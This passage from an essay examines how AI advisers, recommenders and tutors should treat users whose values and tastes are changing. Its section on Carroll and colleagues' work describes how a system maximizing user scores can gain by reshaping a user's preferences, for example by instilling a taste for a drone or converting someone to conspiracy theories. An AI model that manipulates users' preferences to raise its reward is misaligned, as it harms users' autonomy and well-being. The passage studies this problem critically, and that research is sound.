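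*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) offers a rival explanation. A person can hold two best judgments at the same time, one more comprehensive than the other, and act akratically by following the less comprehensive one. The parent might judge that a threat is the best way to get to school on time, but also that it is a bad idea given everything he cares about. If so, a helper's reminder of what the narrower judgment leaves out could help him a lot. On Callard's account, a reminder might have no effect on him in the hallway, and he would need practice in seeing the morning differently. Each account seems true of some mornings, and the parent could find out which applies by trying a reminder.

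Lang draws two practical lessons from Callard. First, an adviser can rule out akrasia if the conflict is extrinsic. For example, if the listener stops playing quartets because her choir now meets in the evenings, she has a scheduling problem. Second, the adviser should support the dominant perspective by default, since the user endorses it on reflection and has often lived by it for a long time. But this default must be open to challenge, because the subordinate perspective may be the beginning of a new aspiration.

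### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to the men hunting for runaways. He believes this is wrong and feels guilty. Philosophers sometimes call this inverse akrasia, because Huck acts better by going against his own judgment than he would have by following it. On Lang's reading, he acts on a way of valuing that he does not yet endorse or fully understand.

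An adviser that always supported Huck's dominant perspective would have urged him to turn Jim in. It could have cited everything he had said on the subject, and his guilt as a sign that he still believed it. The listener might be in a similar position, on a much smaller scale, if she has resolved to love Bartók, as her friend does, but keeps going back to Haydn and feels that she is cheating. She may be avoiding difficult music or developing a taste of her own.

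Readers can tell Huck is right because they know slavery is evil. Lang's adviser could not use this knowledge, since it is supposed to extrapolate from the user's own values without declaring what is right or wrong. It could only ask Huck what he had noticed about Jim that made it so hard to give him up. If Huck described a friend, the adviser would have some reason to think his lie was more than a failure of resolve. But it would have to rely heavily on the conversation, perhaps too heavily when someone else's freedom depends on the answer.

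### Co-reasoning

Lang proposes that when a user's values appear to have changed, the adviser and user work out whether they really have by giving each other reasons, with neither simply deferring. Lang calls this co-reasoning. The adviser can compare the user's behavior over long periods, while the user knows what her life is like outside the conversation and can say how things feel to her.

The adviser first asks about the facts, such as whether the user ever held the value. It then asks what she thought and felt when it gave the advice she rejected, and why the value no longer seems right to her. If she says the value is too demanding, it may ask whether she has felt this before and still lived up to it, and what is different now. It considers whether to revise either model only after asking these questions.

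Lang starts by assuming that people still hold their earlier values unless something has changed. When the user and the adviser disagree about this, both have to justify themselves. The user has to show only that her values really have changed, not that the new ones are better. The listener would not have to defend pop against Haydn, though Lang admits that people explaining why they gave up an old value often end up defending the new one.

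The adviser has to explain why it doubts her, and its explanation has to match how it actually reached that conclusion. Lang acknowledges that the reasons language models later give for their answers sometimes differ sharply from the process that produced those answers, and hopes that recent tools for inspecting the models' inner workings will help. Until such tools are reliable, a user cannot be sure that she is answering the adviser's real grounds for doubt.

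The adviser needs more evidence for a change that is large or poorly explained. The listener could move from Bartók to Haydn just by saying that she likes Haydn more. If she announced one night, with no explanation, that she had never cared about music at all, the adviser would ask for more. When the evidence remains unclear, the adviser should leave its models of the person as they are and wait. It should never veto or coerce. The vegetarian can eat the dish whatever the adviser concludes, because the adviser is only declining to update its models.

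### A conversation with the parent

Suppose the parent tells his AI coach that he is finished with patience. "It was never me," he writes. "Kids have to learn that the world doesn't wait." The coach replies that in January he said he wanted mornings to stop feeling like a fight, and asks whether it misunderstood him. He says it didn't, and that he meant it at the time. His answer makes it unlikely that the coach was wrong from the start about what he wanted.

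The coach asks what has changed since then, and he says he has just seen sense. It asks how this morning went. He says he shouted, his daughter got into the car without a word, and he has felt sick about it all day. The coach says it is doubtful because he is giving up the aim on a day when he fell short of it, and he still minds how she took it. It asks whether he thinks that is unfair.

"I do mind," he writes after a while. "But I'm tired of acting as if being late is fine. It isn't."

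His answer suggests that he is partly excusing a lapse and partly correcting his idea of patience. He still does not want to frighten his daughter, but he no longer thinks that a patient parent would ignore the clock. The coach could keep the aspiration and revise its description, so that the parent he hopes to become also gets everyone to school on time. Lang allows for partial revisions like this. The person who found utilitarianism too demanding might turn out to believe that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so without much sacrifice.

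If the parent had said only that he was exhausted and did not know, the coach should have left its models unchanged and let him go to bed. His answer could have pointed to a real change if he had said that he had been thinking about it since the summer, that his daughter enjoyed being hurried along like a soldier, and that his note from January now read like someone else's. Lang counts feeling estranged from an old aspiration in this way as evidence that a person has really given it up.

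### Guilt and denial

Lang suggests that users' inner conflict, or their feeling that they have betrayed their own integrity, is evidence of akrasia. But people who have really changed can feel guilty too. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty about working on the Sabbath for years after she stops believing it is wrong. On Callard's account, this is expected, because an old way of valuing does not vanish when a person endorses a new one. A lack of guilt is also unclear evidence, since a man who has found a good excuse for shouting may feel fine. Lang accepts that signs of akrasia can mislead, and mentions Huck as a warning.

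Time may be a better way than guilt to tell a lapse from a real change of values. If the vegetarian still rejects vegetarianism a week after the host's meal, with no meat in sight, it is harder to believe that they were only excusing a lapse. Lang's rule of waiting when the evidence is unclear would let an adviser collect such evidence. Waiting may also be reasonable for the user. Callard cites the philosopher Richard Holton, who argues that it can be rational to stick to an earlier resolution without reconsidering it. But waiting does not always settle whether it was a lapse or a real change, because a person who repeats an excuse for long enough can come to believe it.

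A more serious danger is that an adviser that doubts a user's denials may never accept one. Once it has concluded that she is deceiving herself, it can treat each new protest as further self-deception. Lang tries to prevent this by requiring the adviser to give its reasons and to concede when the user provides adequate evidence against them. But the adviser also judges whether her evidence is adequate. The rule against updating in unclear cases also favors the old aspiration, since it stays in the model by default. Lang recognizes that people sometimes cannot say why their values have changed, so the adviser could take a long time to accept the change.

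The danger is smaller if the adviser separates what it concludes about the listener from how it treats her. It can stop suggesting quartets as soon as she asks, even if it is unsure whether she has given up on them. She would then have to explain herself only if she wanted its advice to reflect her new values, and the adviser could drop even that requirement if she kept saying the same thing for a month or two.

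Articulate users would also find it easier to meet the burden of proof. A parent who argues for a living could make an ordinary lapse sound like a considered change of values. Another parent might really have changed but only be able to say that he doesn't want to do this anymore. Lang leaves it to future work to design advisers for people with very little self-insight or limited capacity for long discussions. An adviser could give more weight to what such people do, but three months without a quartet might be a long lapse or a real change.

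Other users may agree with whatever the adviser tells them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes a group of conversations in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about matters such as spending, dating and self-improvement. The conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than 200. Users repeatedly asked whether their choices were okay, replied "you're right" or "I'll do it", and often adopted the AI's standards without thinking them through independently. The study shows that a long conversation about a person's values can be very one-sided, but it does not show how Lang's design would perform, because these AIs were not co-reasoning advisers. Lang treats the adviser's influence on what users value as a separate difficulty, the interference problem.

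### Queloz's objections

Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues that personalized and generalist advisers are both limited because values do not form a tidy system. On Lang's reading, an adviser that assumes they do form one will fail to help people decide what to do. Lang also quotes Queloz's objection that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide." Suppose the coach correctly predicts that the parent will keep trying to be patient. The parent still has to decide whether to keep trying, and the prediction gives him no reason to. If he treated it as the answer, he would be following his past behavior instead of making the decision himself.

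Lang replies that this objection succeeds only against advisers that tell users what their aspirations are or how to act, whereas co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. If Callard is right that people cannot settle intrinsic conflicts by deliberating, the parent has to decide what to do about his conflict, and no calculation could replace his decision. Lang agrees with Queloz that AI may help people bear the burden of agency but should not relieve them of it.

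This is a good defense of the conversation, but the design still relies heavily on prediction. The adviser chooses its advice by predicting what will narrow the gap between its two models, and Lang says it tells users what it thinks they would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wished to be. For an aspirant, that can only be a guess. The adviser could make it easier for her to disagree by presenting it as a guess.

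*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz's invited commentary on Lang's proposal, concentrates on unequal power. In a passage Lang quotes, Queloz imagines an adviser telling a user that they felt differently on "132 prior occasions" and that their present denial is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but a user with an ordinary memory will find it hard to resist.

In a published reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang accepts this description and sees nothing wrong with the result. Lang argues that if 30 of someone's closest friends and relatives gave the same evidence, or if she found the same pattern in her own journal, she ought to find it hard to resist. That is right about what she used to value, but the evidence is much weaker on whether she has just changed, because anyone who changes has a long record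 of having been different, and the first sign of a real change will always look like an outlier. Friends can also disagree about what the pattern means, and she can reread a journal. An adviser that relied on 132 occasions should at least let her see them.

Queloz also worries that personalized advisers could turn injustices into problems of self-improvement. Suppose the parent's employer has moved the start of his shift to half past eight, and the school gates don't open until a quarter past. He might shout every morning for a month and then announce that he has given up on patience. A coach that considered only Lang's three explanations would ask whether its model was wrong, whether his values had changed or whether he was making excuses, and could easily miss the new start time. Lang replies that an adviser need not encourage users to see their problems as purely personal, since this depends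 on what they value. But the parent came to the coach about his temper, so unless it asks what else has changed in his mornings, they may never discuss his hours.

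## What happens when an aspiration becomes a system's objective

Lang's adviser would question a user before revising its model of her, but a music app may not. The app's engineers give it a reward function, which scores each outcome, and train it to choose whatever brings the highest total score. The score might count the songs a listener finishes or the ones she marks as liked. Either way, it usually treats her tastes as fixed. But an aspirant hopes her tastes will change, and the music the app plays can change them.

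### Whose scores count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that makes a series of choices. It consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one reward function, which scores the outcomes. In the new model, a person has a different reward function for each state of mind she might be in. That state of mind, written θ (theta), includes anything that affects how she would score an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation, and so change the scores she gives to everything that follows.

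In the standard model, the best plan is simply the one with the highest expected total. Here, someone first has to decide which state of mind does the scoring. Let R(θ, a) be the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. The app acts on n evenings, numbered from 0, and θₙ is her state of mind after the last one. Three possible objectives are:

- Her initial self scores every evening: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, a₁) + … + R(θ₀, aₙ₋₁).
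- Her self at each moment scores that evening: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).
- Her final self scores every evening in retrospect: R(θₙ, a₀) + R(θₙ, a₁) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ₋₁).

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose which of a person's selves to use, without noticing it. Recommenders that learn from clicks as they happen come closest to using the self at each moment. Developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers come closest to using the final self. Those who learn someone's preferences once and then train a system on them for a long time are in effect using the initial self.

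### Ten evenings of music

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the app plays the quartet listener one kind of music for ten evenings. She gives pop a score of 8 every time. She gives quartets 3 at first, then one more point with each hearing, up to 9. The app can also play an ambient drone, a slow electronic hum that takes no effort to follow. She has never asked for anything like it, but she gives it 2 the first time, 6 the second and 10 from then on.

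| Tastes used for scoring | Pop | Quartets | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial tastes | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Her tastes at each moment | 80 | 69 | 88 |
| Her final tastes | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The 69 for quartets is the sum of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and four 9s. By her final tastes, even the first quartet counts as 9, although it bored her when she heard it.

An app that used her initial tastes would play pop indefinitely, while one that used either of the other objectives would play the drone, because a taste for it would be the easiest to instill in her. Her request to love quartets doesn't affect any of the totals.

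If the app had no drone to play, her final tastes would favor quartets by 90 to 80. This looks like what she wanted, but it depends on her coming to enjoy quartets more than the pop songs she has known since school, which she never said was necessary. If her score for quartets stopped rising at 7, they would total 70 and the app would play pop, even if she had come to hear everything her friend hears.

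Scoring by her tastes at each moment has a different problem, which is that the app's choice depends on how far ahead it plans. With only pop and quartets on offer, quartets fall 15 points behind over the first six evenings, then gain one point an evening and draw level on evening 21. An app that planned three weeks ahead would have no reason to start on quartets, while one that planned a month ahead would play them every night. An engineer who chose the planning period for technical reasons would also be deciding whether the app helped her.

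One fix is to allow only changes of taste that the person has requested. This rules out the drone, but the listener can describe her goal only in outline, as hearing what her friend heard. Suppose the app finds that she quickly warms to string-quartet arrangements of pop songs. She may love these quartets, but they are probably not what she meant, and she could say so if the app asked. It would be harder for her to tell whether a taste for the gentlest slow movements was a step toward her goal or a substitute for it, because she doesn't yet know what she is missing.

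### Why no formula settles it

The change at evening 21 illustrates a more general result, which Carroll and colleagues proved for simple cases where a person's tastes can change only once and cannot change back. If her long-run average score would be higher after the change, a system that maximizes the scores she gives at each moment has an incentive to cause it, provided the system plans far enough ahead. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will show them to him.

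Planning over a shorter horizon does not reliably prevent this kind of influence. Clickbait scores well immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

Using the initial self can lock people into their original views, though it might seem safer because the system gains nothing from scores the person has not yet learned to give. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's original views might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have questioned. Using the initial self can also push someone into a life he will dislike. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike it. By his original scores, the assistant should still encourage him. An app that held the listener to her January plan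 could make the same mistake.

Their example of Alice is closer to the case of the short-tempered parent. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content but eating badly. An AI coach trained the same way could teach the parent to stop minding that he shouts.

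Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either could reward undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. Two of them take as their standard how a person's tastes would have developed without the system, which is little use to someone who wants help changing more than she would alone. Another, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, accepts a plan only if the person would score it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind she could reach. Suppose the listener would play pop without the app. By her initial tastes, ten evenings of quartets score 50 points lower than ten evenings of pop, so this rule would forbid the help she asked for.

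A defender of the rule could reply that 3 is too low a score for a quartet because her initial self wanted to change. That seems right, since the 3 records how much she enjoys the sound but not her wish to understand it. But the model gives a person no direct way to score a change in her own scoring, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding one. They also leave out states of mind that people aspire to but could never reach. A designer could let the aspirational self do the scoring. This would be a version of another of the eight objectives, in which someone picks one state of mind as the correct one. The designer would then have to invent the scores, because the listener cannot yet supply them.

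Their most important example for aspirants is an AI personal trainer. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, does not want the trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has, she is glad and wants it to do so again next time. The scores are identical to those in Bob's case. Many people would approve of nudging Diana, and hardly anyone would approve of converting Bob, so a formula based only on the scores must get at least one of the two cases wrong.

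The same is true of the quartets and the drone. If someone swapped their labels in the table, the arithmetic would stay the same, even though the listener would have asked for the other one. Her request could be added to the model. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete descriptions of the cases, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without first settling on a theory of how.

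### The standard of a good assistant

Micah Carroll, the lead author of that work, also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), which argues that preferences should not be the target for a general-purpose assistant at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and some of those values do not share a common scale. The table's scores assume that the listener can say how many dull minutes it is worth sitting through to recognize a theme when the cello takes it over, but she may have no answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trades.

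For broader systems, they propose standards that fit the system's role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. People already judge teachers this way. They don't choose the best violin teacher by how much enjoyment pupils report, either during the lessons or ten years later. The proposal also explains what is wrong with the drone. A teacher who was asked to cultivate a taste for quartets and instead cultivated one for humming noises would have failed, however happy the pupil was.

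It is less helpful when the role is unclear. A teacher may reasonably mention that a student hasn't practiced for a week, while a friend choosing music for a tired guest probably shouldn't bring up practice, and a music app could be in either role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda and keep their arguments brief, so they do not work out what a good assistant owes to someone whose preferences are changing.

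### Governing the change itself

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, return to the mathematics. They argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern that influence. In their model, a person's preferences have layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and lasting commitments to abstract values. The listener's wish for pop tonight and her wish to become someone who loves quartets would belong to different layers. The system tries to improve her well-being, as far as it can estimate it, but has to respect five constraints. It must:

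- limit conflict between the layers;
- produce a result that she endorses at the end;
- limit how far it shifts her preferences;
- avoid worsening the factual errors behind them;
- keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limit on shifting her preferences can allow the quartets and rule out the drone. If her scores would have stayed the same without the app, the shift each evening is the difference between the score she gives the music and the score she would have given it at the start. These shifts add up to 39 points for the quartets and 68 for the drone, so a limit of 50 would allow only the quartets. But nothing in the example justifies choosing 50. A drone that she came to like more slowly, by one point per hearing, would total only 44 points and be allowed.

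A baseline that works better comes from Kanwal and Tran, who suggest that in education the right comparison may be with what a human tutor would have done. If the listener had asked a tutor for help with quartets, the tutor would also have raised her score for them, so an app that did the same would use up little of its allowance, while one that taught her to love the drone would use up much more. But the designer would still have to choose the tutor, and a tutor who loved Bartók would set a different baseline from one who loved Haydn.

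Two of the constraints, endorsement and conflict, could even work against her. Endorsement depends on her preferences at the end, so she would give it as readily if she ended up content with drone music as if she had come to love quartets. An aspirant's layers also disagree almost every evening she is tired. The app could reduce that conflict by helping her to love quartets or by talking her out of wanting to, and the second might well be quicker. Kanwal and Tran want systems to bring everyday choices into line with deeper commitments, but their formula measures only the amount of disagreement.

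The constraint on factual errors is more promising. The listener might believe that everyone who loves quartets loved them from the first bar, and conclude from her boredom that she never will. An app could correct her without pushing her toward any particular taste. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed the students' preferences about their education.

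They criticize the rule requiring approval from every possible self because it would often recommend doing nothing, as it does for the listener. But they describe their own proposal as a sketch. They leave open how to measure the layers, how much conflict or influence to allow, and which baseline to use. They also have not tested a system built on the proposal.

### Recommenders that help people explore

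Researchers have tested simpler systems on people who chose a new kind of music to explore. In *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration*, Liang and Willemsen (2019) noted that people sometimes want a recommender to guide them toward new preferences, and compared three ways of choosing the first tracks. In a longer study, *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) ran four sessions over six weeks. They analyzed data from 338 people who completed at least the first two sessions, 251 of whom completed all four. Each participant picked one of 13 genres, most often classical.

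The app then gave each of them a playlist from that genre. One group's playlist leaned toward tracks similar to what they already liked, and the other group's leaned toward tracks typical of the genre. From the second session on, participants could move a slider between the two kinds. The playlist they started with affected where they set the slider a week later, but this effect soon faded. On average, they settled near the middle.

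People who had chosen a genre far from their usual tastes found the typical tracks more helpful and more satisfying than the personalized ones. This is mild evidence against always starting people on whatever sounds most familiar. Interest did decline, however, with 86 percent of participants reporting that they played the first playlist more than once and 55 percent reporting the same for the third.

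To see whether tastes had changed, Liang and Willemsen compared participants' most-played Spotify tracks at the first and last sessions. They measured how far these tracks were from the chosen genre in energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound. The average distance fell by about 0.034 on a measure whose plotted values ran from 0 to 1, a statistically significant but small change. The drop was larger among people whose first playlist had been typical of the genre.

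This is weak evidence of new tastes. The researchers had asked participants to play the playlists, so some of the change may come from following that request. A person could also move closer to classical music on these four features by playing quiet acoustic pop. The study had no comparison group without the app, and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the app caused the change. They took no measurements after the sixth week, so they could not tell whether the change lasted.

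A follow-up study, *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people do better if they approach a new genre gradually. Participants chose 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre they wanted to get to know. They then received 120 songs in six batches within two weeks. One group heard only the new genre from the start. For two other groups, the system built chains of similar songs leading from their favorites to the new genre. In one of these groups, it also used participants' likes and dislikes to choose which chains to follow.

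By the end, the gradual groups rated their affinity for the new genre at 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.94 for the group that started with it. They liked 34 percent of the songs they heard from the new genre, compared with 12 percent for the other group. Using likes and dislikes seemed to help a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 21 people finished the study, six of them in the group that went straight to the new genre, and some participants worked for a music video platform. Nonnemaker and colleagues did not report a later follow-up.

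The design avoids the drone, because the participant names the destination and the system adjusts only the route. A weaker version of the problem remains within the genre. The system learns from likes, so it will tend to lead the listener to whichever quartets she finds easiest to enjoy. That may be a sensible place to start, but she could end up staying there. Nonnemaker and colleagues add that a company could use the same method to lead people to a genre the company chooses, such as sponsored music.

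Only one of these experiments checked on people some time after the recommendations had stopped. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. Participants listened to a three-minute mix of it on each of 20 weekdays. One group heard 20 different styles and the other only trance. Four weeks after the last mix, the share open to at least an hour of electronic music a week had risen from 73.3 to 85.7 percent in the varied group, and from 75.5 to 81.9 percent in the trance group.

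So some openness may last a month after the recommendations end. But the study had no control group without mixes, and the participants had not asked to like electronic music, so they were not aspirants. Being open to a genre is also much weaker than loving it. A test of how quickly people associated electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words even showed a less favorable pattern in the varied group. The share with a positive association fell from 40 to 26.2 percent, while the share with a negative one rose from 17.8 to 28.6 percent.

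The varied group showed more curiosity. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with nine in the trance group, although the varied group seemed to like its music slightly less. Some people in the varied group explored even the mixes that their group had mostly disliked. An app that learned only from likes would have counted those mixes as failures and might have stopped playing music that people wanted to learn more about.

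## AI tutors and the student who asks for the answer

Education researchers have run many trials of what happens when an AI gives learners what they ask for. They can measure the results with exams, while music apps are hard to test because researchers have no exam for whether someone loves quartets. Suppose a student got through high school mathematics by memorizing procedures, and enrolled in a college course because she wanted to understand the subject. Her last homework problem is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². At eleven one night, she asks an AI tutor for the solution and doesn't want an explanation.

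The tutor could help her finish the task by giving her a correct proof to copy. It could help her learn to write such proofs herself. Or it could encourage the love of mathematics she hopes to acquire. If she drew the odd numbers as dots, she might notice that each one fits around two sides of a square to make the next larger square. She might then wonder, unprompted, whether cubes do something similar.

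Only the love of the subject is an aspiration in the strict sense. A student who wants to write proofs to pass an exam already knows what the skill is for. Skill still matters to an aspirant, since it is hard to love a subject one can't do. MacIntyre similarly thinks that only people who have played chess can recognize what is good about it. But plenty of skilled students gladly give up mathematics after their last exam. If a tutor weakens a student's skill, that is a bad sign for her aspiration, but a gain in skill is only a weak sign that the tutor is helping it.

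### Practice with AI, tests without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practiced with an open chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a guarded tutor, based on the same model, GPT-4, that gave teacher-designed hints but withheld solutions. A third group practiced without AI. Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the open chatbot and 127 percent higher with the guarded tutor than without AI.

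The students then took a test without AI, and those who had used the open chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. The guarded tutor largely prevented the harm. But although its students' practice grades had more than doubled, they did no better on the test than those who had practiced alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have badly misjudged both groups.

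*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 52 programmers, who were older and more experienced. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an assistant that would write the full solution if asked. On a quiz taken without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical programmer in the group without the assistant outscored roughly three-quarters of the other group. The assistant also didn't save a significant amount of time.

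The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The way people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two others began with the same kind of request as the mathematics student, having the assistant write the code, but then questioned it until they understood. They averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may mean only that better programmers chose those approaches.

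Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn Trio for its own sake. A student who wants to understand mathematics has more reason to read a solution closely, at least when she isn't exhausted.

### Trials that favor AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The students they randomly allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it immediately afterward. A week later the advantage was 0.21, just short of statistical significance.

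Most students who used the AI had it explain things. About 9 percent had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays far above those of the group without AI. When these students wrote another essay without help a week later, the advantage was gone. There were only a few of them, but the result resembles what happened to the Turkish students who used the open chatbot.

The undergraduates also had less to gain from a shortcut than a student at home, who can stop working as soon as she has the answer. Their session had a fixed length, most used all of it, and their pay depended partly on how well they did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them. The study was observational, but it includes work done outside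 supervised sessions.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of 2026, which tested tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. The trial included 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and machine learning, and randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Many instructors built coaches that asked Socratic questions, or tutors that set practice problems. On exams without AI, students in the classes with the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

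Students in the other classes could presumably still use chatbots on their own, so the trial mostly shows what a teacher's design adds. It was too small to show which designs worked best. It was also hard to keep the chatbots from giving answers. One instructor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but it still gave too much away.

Two shorter trials also had encouraging results for AI tutoring. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British students who prepared for science exams with an AI tutor outscored those who revised as usual by 0.33 standard deviations. But nearly a third of the students dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without the tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and found equivalent gains.

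Together, the trials provide good evidence that AI can build skill when the student still does the thinking, but little evidence that the mathematics student would learn much by copying a proof.

### How the study modes work

The companies behind the main chatbots have built this idea into their products. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a setting in which ChatGPT uses guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving answers outright. It may ask a student what she already knows, where she got stuck or what she would try next. In the odd-numbers example, it might have her add up the first three or four and look for a pattern. If she asks for the answer, ChatGPT reminds her that she will learn more by working it out, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025).

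Study mode is less strict than that headline suggests. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer. On a computer, a student can leave it by deleting the word "Study" from the message box with one keystroke.

Heymans (2025) introduced Google's version in *Guided Learning in Gemini*. It breaks a problem into steps, asks open-ended questions and adapts its explanations to the student. In *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, Google says the mode will help a student with her homework but won't do it for her. It too is a switch in the message box, according to Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*. The mode uses LearnLM, a family of models that Google trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors who supervised LearnLM in British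 classrooms sent the vast majority of its draft messages without editing them.

Claude also has a Learning Mode that guides students toward an answer without doing the work for them, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. A student using any of these tools can still open an ordinary chatbot in another browser tab.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics than students who used Google and YouTube without AI. The two groups' neuroscience scores showed no clear difference. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's guiding questions helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well.

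### Who uses them, and for how long

American students send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages about classwork and homework in the busiest weeks, according to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say there how many of these messages students send in study mode.

*Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) followed 11,406 university students who had access to an AI tutor for their courses. About 61 percent tried it, and half of those had five or fewer sessions. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then declined, though some students used it more as the term went on. In another university study, *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), students could choose among general, homework and practice modes. They held 54 percent of their conversations in homework mode and used practice mode much less.

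Students who use a tutor often try to get past its guidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analyzed 500 conversations and classified 92 percent of activity on an open chatbot as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5 percent on more restricted tools. About half of the students ignored guidance, and 18 percent directly asked for answers. They did this more often around assessments, when they presumably had less time to explore.

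Students describe their own use of AI somewhat more favorably. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of college science students in which 54 percent said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent said they used it as a shortcut. Many students probably do both at different times, so a request for a solution at eleven o'clock is weak evidence that the mathematics student has stopped wanting to understand the subject.

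### Measuring love of a subject

None of these trials reports whether students came to love what they were studying. Nearly all the results are test scores, which measure skill. A few trials also measured enjoyment or satisfaction, which are closer to what an aspirant wants but can mislead.

In the essay experiment, students with access to AI rated their enjoyment 11 percent higher, though this result too fell just short of statistical significance. They may have enjoyed having their questions answered, or writing less of the essay themselves. In Contractor and Reyes's model, either could make the task more pleasant. Among the programmers, both groups reported high enjoyment even though one had learned much less. Li and colleagues found no detectable change in course satisfaction or engagement, despite the higher exam scores. Six of their classes used AI to have students reflect on why the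 course mattered to them, but the trial couldn't isolate the effect of doing so.

Persistence may be a better sign, since people who love mathematics tend to stay with a hard problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* summarizes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at mathematics and reading with AI help but persisted less afterward when they had to work alone. That is worrying for an aspirant, although a student may also persist out of fear of failing.

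OpenAI acknowledges that exam scores don't always reflect changes in persistence and motivation. It is studying a broader set of measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. One of these measures, autonomous motivation, tracks how far learners shape their own studies instead of letting the model direct them. This would be useful to know, but a student can direct her own studies for years because she wants a well-paid job.

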